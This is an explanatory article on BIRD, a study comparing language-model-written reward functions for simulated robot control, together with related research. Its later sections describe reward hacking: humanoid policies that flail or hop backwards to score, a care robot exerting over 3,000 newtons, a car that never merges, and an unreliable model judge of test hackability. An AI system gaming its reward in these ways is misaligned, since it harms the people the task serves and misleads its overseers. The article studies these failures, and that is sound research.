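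| Benchmark | Tasks | What the benchmark score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | Ten for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer | Share of attempts that succeed |
| MuJoCo | Five simple control tasks, such as hopping | A physical quantity, such as distance travelled |
| Assistax | Four for a care robot, such as feeding a person | Share of time with the tool in place and suitable contact force |
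| HumanoidBench | Walking and crawling | Forward speed, up to 1 metre per second |

Each benchmark also comes with a hand-written reward function, which BIRD calls the *reference reward*. The model that writes new rewards is not given this function, but Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent and R\* all use it to choose the best new reward on benchmarks other than Meta-World, so any fault in it affects their choice. RDA uses a vision-language model instead, and CARD does not rank its rewards.

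One round of Eureka, on the task of pressing a button with a robot arm, shows how much rewards for the same task can vary. The model wrote eight reward programs. All eight ran and passed the checks, and each was used to train one policy for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts, and the worst never did. Eureka kept the best reward, which included terms for reaching for the button, pressing it and staying centred.

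### REvolve ahead, the rest close together

REvolve did best on every benchmark except HumanoidBench, where RDA was ahead. Among the other methods, none consistently beat another by more than the margin of error. REvolve led because it did fairly well everywhere. When the researchers added two of their own methods to the comparison, REvolve had the highest average on only two of the 20 tasks that separated the methods, the same number as RDA and RF-Agent.

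CARD used a tenth of the training and did worse than the other methods, but by less than the researchers expected given that difference. Writing many rewards in each round therefore seems to bring diminishing returns.

Extra rounds do too. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. To see how the rewards changed, they measured each round's best reward against the reference reward using *EPIC distance*. This measure first removes any potential-based shaping, then calculates

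D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and about 0.71 for unrelated ones. On Meta-World, the rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD had an average distance of about 0.2, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. Further rounds did not bring them closer. In 40 combinations of method and task, the distance clearly fell in one and rose in ten. Nor did rewards closer to the reference lead to better policies.

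Ma and colleagues had found mostly weak correlations between Eureka's rewards and human-written ones, but they did not remove shaping first, and they used different tasks and an older model. These public benchmarks may also have been in Claude Opus 5's training data.

BIRD compares five rounds of revision with the same total number of rewards written in one round without feedback, a comparison missing from the original Eureka experiments. On the ten Meta-World tasks, a single round of 80 rewards did about as well as five rounds of 16, with a success rate 0.01 higher. With only 16 rewards in total, several smaller rounds did better than a single round on three of the harder tasks and made little difference on the other seven. Revision therefore helps when the task is hard and the number of rewards is small. Ma's group had called the evolutionary search "indispensable", which is too strong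 for a newer model on tasks it often solves at the first attempt.

### Four useful choices out of 30

The researchers then switched 30 design choices on, mostly one at a time, in Eureka, RDA and CARD. They used nine tasks, with five searches for each combination. Only four choices clearly helped:

- **Keeping the policy from its best moment.** A policy can learn to open a drawer and then get worse with more training. This choice evaluates the saved version that earned the highest return from the reward it was training on, instead of the last version.
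- **Summarising the feedback.** The model that revises the reward reads a summary of the evaluation.
- **Ranking rewards by task success.** This is unsurprising, since success is what the final comparison measures on most of these tasks.
- **Showing the model four turns of history.** The model can take earlier exchanges into account when it writes a new reward.

Choosing the version with the highest return needs no outside measure of success, which makes it useful for methods like RDA, but it assumes that a higher return means better behaviour. If the reward has a loophole, that version may be the one that exploits it most.

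Many popular ideas had no clear benefit, including giving the model the simulator's source code, adding advice on writing rewards and starting each policy from the best one so far. Feedback on each component of the reward, the core of Eureka's reward reflection, did not clearly help either, although it had in the original tests. The other methods also did not clearly improve when they searched with separate populations, as REvolve does, so the reason for REvolve's lead is still unknown.

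The other 26 choices may still be useful. Their effects varied a lot between tasks, and nine tasks are too few to detect a small average gain. But even if none of the 30 choices had a real effect, one or two would probably look clearly helpful or harmful by chance.

Research on writing programs with language models supports the same conclusion, though less consistently. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared elaborate evolutionary systems with two simple methods. One generated many programs independently, and the other showed the model some earlier programs that had run. At equal budgets, at least one of the simple methods matched or beat the elaborate system in every setting. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) objects that these methods did not consistently beat both of the leading systems in any field, and did worse in the three fields it tested,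 but the alternative it proposes is also simple.

### ERA-U and ERA-S

To find out whether simple choices add up, the researchers started from RDA and tried 24 versions on four Meta-World tasks that the published methods had not already mastered. They generally changed one choice, or one group of related choices, at a time. They stopped when a version's success rate was 0.21 higher than RDA's, and called it ERA-U. It makes five additions to RDA:

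- The model describes its design in words before writing the code.
- Each policy is evaluated at its best moment, as described above.
- The visual judge scores each policy twice on a continuous scale.
- The judge receives data on the simulator's state as well as images.
- A new reward replaces the current one only if it scores higher.

The U in ERA-U stands for unsupervised, because the method never uses the benchmark's measure of success during a search. ERA-S, the supervised version, differs only in ranking rewards by the reference reward instead of the judge's ratings. The researchers did not tune it further.

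In a Bradley–Terry ranking over all 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve, and ERA-U was clearly ahead of RDA. The paper is inconsistent about whether ERA-U beat REvolve, so those two are best treated as about equal. Both new methods kept their places when the researchers excluded the four tasks they had used during development, which is good evidence that the methods are not just tuned to those tasks.

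It is harder to tell which design choice was responsible. The version just before ERA-U was only 0.01 ahead of RDA. The last step added the best-moment rule, but it also let every training run finish and raised the number of policies to 40, and these two changes together tripled the amount of training. The margins of error for the leading versions overlapped, and the researchers chose between them partly by judgement. ERA-S also keeps RDA's practice of starting each policy from the best one so far, so its final policy may have had up to five times as much training as REvolve's. However, this practice showed no clear benefit when design choices were tested individually.

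No other method received similar tuning. The researchers expect further search to produce something considerably better, and they present the two recipes as evidence that a small search over simple choices can improve results substantially, not as methods to adopt. They did not vary the language models or test anything outside robot control.

### What human raters thought of the policies

Two of the authors rated 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated *completion* (how fully the robot did the task) and, for most clips, *naturalness* (whether it did the task in the way they expected). The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's score for the same clip, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For HumanoidBench, this score comes from the reference reward.

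| Benchmark | Average score | Average completion rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Agreement is weak on the last two benchmarks, for opposite reasons. On Assistax, the raters were more lenient than the benchmark. They saw the care robot's arm reach the person and hold a plausible position, but the video often did not show whether the tool was touching the right spot, so the raters were probably wrong in many of these cases. On HumanoidBench, the raters were stricter, because the benchmark gave credit for upright, forward movement that they did not consider walking or crawling.

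The study had only two raters, and both knew its purpose. They agreed well on completion, with a correlation of 0.83 over 24 shared clips, but less well on naturalness, with a correlation of 0.54 over 17. They gave the humanoids the lowest possible naturalness score in 70 of 73 ratings, which left little room for disagreement.

When a policy behaves badly, or seems to, the cause may be a bad generated reward, a bad reference measure or a bad visual judge. The button-pressing reward that produced a 0% success rate is an example of a bad generated reward. Eureka discarded it after one training run because Meta-World's measure of success is sound. A better search reduces the problem of bad generated rewards, but it can make the other two problems worse because it is more effective at finding whatever a faulty measure or judge scores highly.

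### When the reference measure is wrong

Nine of the 67 humanoid policies in the clips earned at least 75% of the reference score for walking or crawling, but the robots flailed wildly and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the learning process was to blame, the BIRD researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the trained policies. These two policies involved no generated reward or learning algorithm, so the fault must lie in the reference reward.

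Meser, Bhatt and colleagues (2024) had already run into this fault. In *MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control*, they used a motion planner instead of reinforcement learning and found that HumanoidBench's rewards led to undesirable and unrealistic behaviour. When they added reward terms that stabilised the robot's movements, it achieved the benchmark's highest scores on the tasks they tried, with a realistic posture and smooth control. A robot can therefore score highly with a natural gait, but the original reward does not require one.

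A larger group of raters reached a similar conclusion about humanoids. In *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024), 46 people compared clips from two methods that earned similar rewards, and a large majority found one method's movements more natural. On a task with stairs, the less natural method earned the higher score.

In the most worrying BIRD example, the simulated care robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) specifies a contact force of 3 newtons and a tool speed of 0.1 metres per second for this task. A policy that scored well on the reference reward at one point pressed with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, which would cause a real patient severe pain. A reward added up over 1,000 time steps can stay high despite one dangerous moment.

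Assistax can detect excessive force because it includes a separate preference reward for how the person wants the robot to behave, which covers force, speed and repeated poking. The policy did badly on this reward. The search still found a policy that used excessive force because it selected rewards with the task's reference reward and did not use the preference reward.

The BIRD researchers expect the gap between scores and natural behaviour to widen as search methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. They did not test this prediction, but it follows from how selection works. If hopping backwards earns as much reward as walking, a stronger search will not favour walking.

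### When the visual judge is wrong

RDA and ERA-U avoid the reference reward by having Claude Opus 5 look at 20 still frames from each attempt. The frames can show whether a drawer is open, but not how hard a tool is pressing on an arm. The researchers suggest this is why RDA's results on Assistax and HumanoidBench were uneven. ERA-U's judge also receives simulator data, a sensible remedy where such data exist.

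On policies with low or middling benchmark scores, the judge's ratings were about as close to the benchmark as the human ratings. On high-scoring policies, the judge's ratings were off by about 0.42 on average, while the human ratings stayed at around 0.23. Some disagreement with the benchmark is justified, such as when a policy scores well at walking but actually hops. But the human raters saw the same faults, so this doesn't explain the judge's much larger gap. A method that depends on the judge may therefore stop improving once its policies are fairly good, because the judge's ratings no longer identify the best one.

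Some camera angles also hid the part of the scene that mattered, but the judge scored those clips anyway. After people noticed the problem, the researchers remade the videos. Some of the written task descriptions were also inaccurate. If nobody had been watching the videos, an automated search would have treated the judge's scores as valid.

### Is reward code safer because people can read it?

A popular argument for having language models write rewards as code is that people can check the code. *GRACE* (2025), which writes reward programs from expert demonstrations, describes such rewards as "inherently interpretable and verifiable", unlike neural networks. Model-written rewards can also be short. In *Text2Touch* (2025), where a robot hand turns objects by touch, they used about a tenth as many variables and a quarter as many lines as the human-written reward, and led to better policies.

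Reading a reward function can reveal some faults before any training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight checks, one of which is to look for missing terms. A reader applying that check could notice that HumanoidBench's walking reward covers posture, speed and effort but has no term for stepping with alternate legs.

Another check is to calculate the average reward for whole drives. Suppose a successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. Even with that crash penalty, a car that crashes on one drive in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is more than a parked car earns. Its average falls to 0 only when it crashes on one drive in six.

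Knox's group calculated how safe a car would have to be for driving to score better than staying parked under nine published driving rewards. Even the strictest reward favoured driving at crash rates per kilometre up to about 2,000 times what the group estimated for legally drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. These faults were present in the published rewards, but finding them took arithmetic about complete drives, which the original designers had apparently not done.

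Experiments suggest that looking at the code is much less reliable than such calculations. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 practitioners on pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, the gridworld from Booth's experiments, in which a reward function is only four numbers. Participants could also see an expert's ranking of 12 recorded attempts. In 65% of cases they picked the reward function that trained the better agent, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and over half of them did no better than chance.

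The participants did much better, at 93%, when they also saw an alignment score. Like the filter in the Gran Turismo system, the score measures how well a reward's ranking of recorded attempts matches a set of preferences, here the expert's. The researchers deliberately chose rewards that are easy to misjudge, so the 65% without the score may be low for ordinary cases. But most real rewards are far more complicated than four numbers, which could make them harder to judge.

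In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could read the code for every term and see the returns of recorded attempts, and some also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on the rewards landed on target 63% of the time on average when the practitioners had seen the score, and 20% when they had not. The group without the score had only five people, and its average and standard error imply that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four rewards almost never did.

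Checks on recorded attempts also have limits. During the development of ERA-U, a program checked whether each new reward gave an expert a higher score than a policy that moved at random. The researchers removed this check because it rejected none of about 600 rewards. A reward can easily pass such a test and still be hard to learn from, or give even higher scores to behaviour that appears in none of the recordings.

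### Faults that appear only after training

A policy's behaviour also depends on the learning algorithm, so it can't always be predicted from the reward alone. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid to walk using two algorithms with the same reward. The humanoid walked naturally with PPO, but with their own algorithm, FastTD3, it jerked its arms so abruptly that they considered the policy unusable on a real robot. Stronger penalties fixed this, but with the new reward PPO learned to walk too slowly. BIRD trained its humanoids with FastTD3, so the algorithm may have contributed to their flailing, although the hand-written policies show that the reference reward is also at fault.

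A more capable policy can likewise find a loophole that a weaker one misses. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained neural networks of different sizes to control a car joining a simulated motorway. The reward was the average speed of all the cars, which seems close to the true aim of shortening everyone's journey. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road and never merged. This raised the average speed by keeping the motorway traffic fast, but left the car's passengers stuck.

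One study tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings. In five cases, larger networks did worse on the true aim, and in four of those the decline was sudden. Watching a small policy first would therefore have given false reassurance. The rewards had not changed, and in most cases they still correlated strongly with the true aim.

Having another model do the reading does not solve the problem. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a model judged whether newly written tests would stop incorrect programs from earning a reward. Running the tests settled 61 of its judgments, and 30 of those were wrong.

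Readable code also helps reviewers less if good rewards look strange, as Ma and colleagues believe some of Eureka's do. To avoid discarding some of the best rewards, reviewers then have to accept strange ones, and they will sometimes approve a mistake.

Another approach is to make what the agent has learned readable, as well as its reward. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) proposes optimizing a language model's prompt, as GEPA does, instead of its weights. If the search finds a cheat that raises the score, the instruction to cheat may appear in the prompt, where a person can read it. A walking robot's policy is a neural network and can't be read this way, so someone still has to watch the robot and measure things the video does not show, such as the force on a patient's arm.
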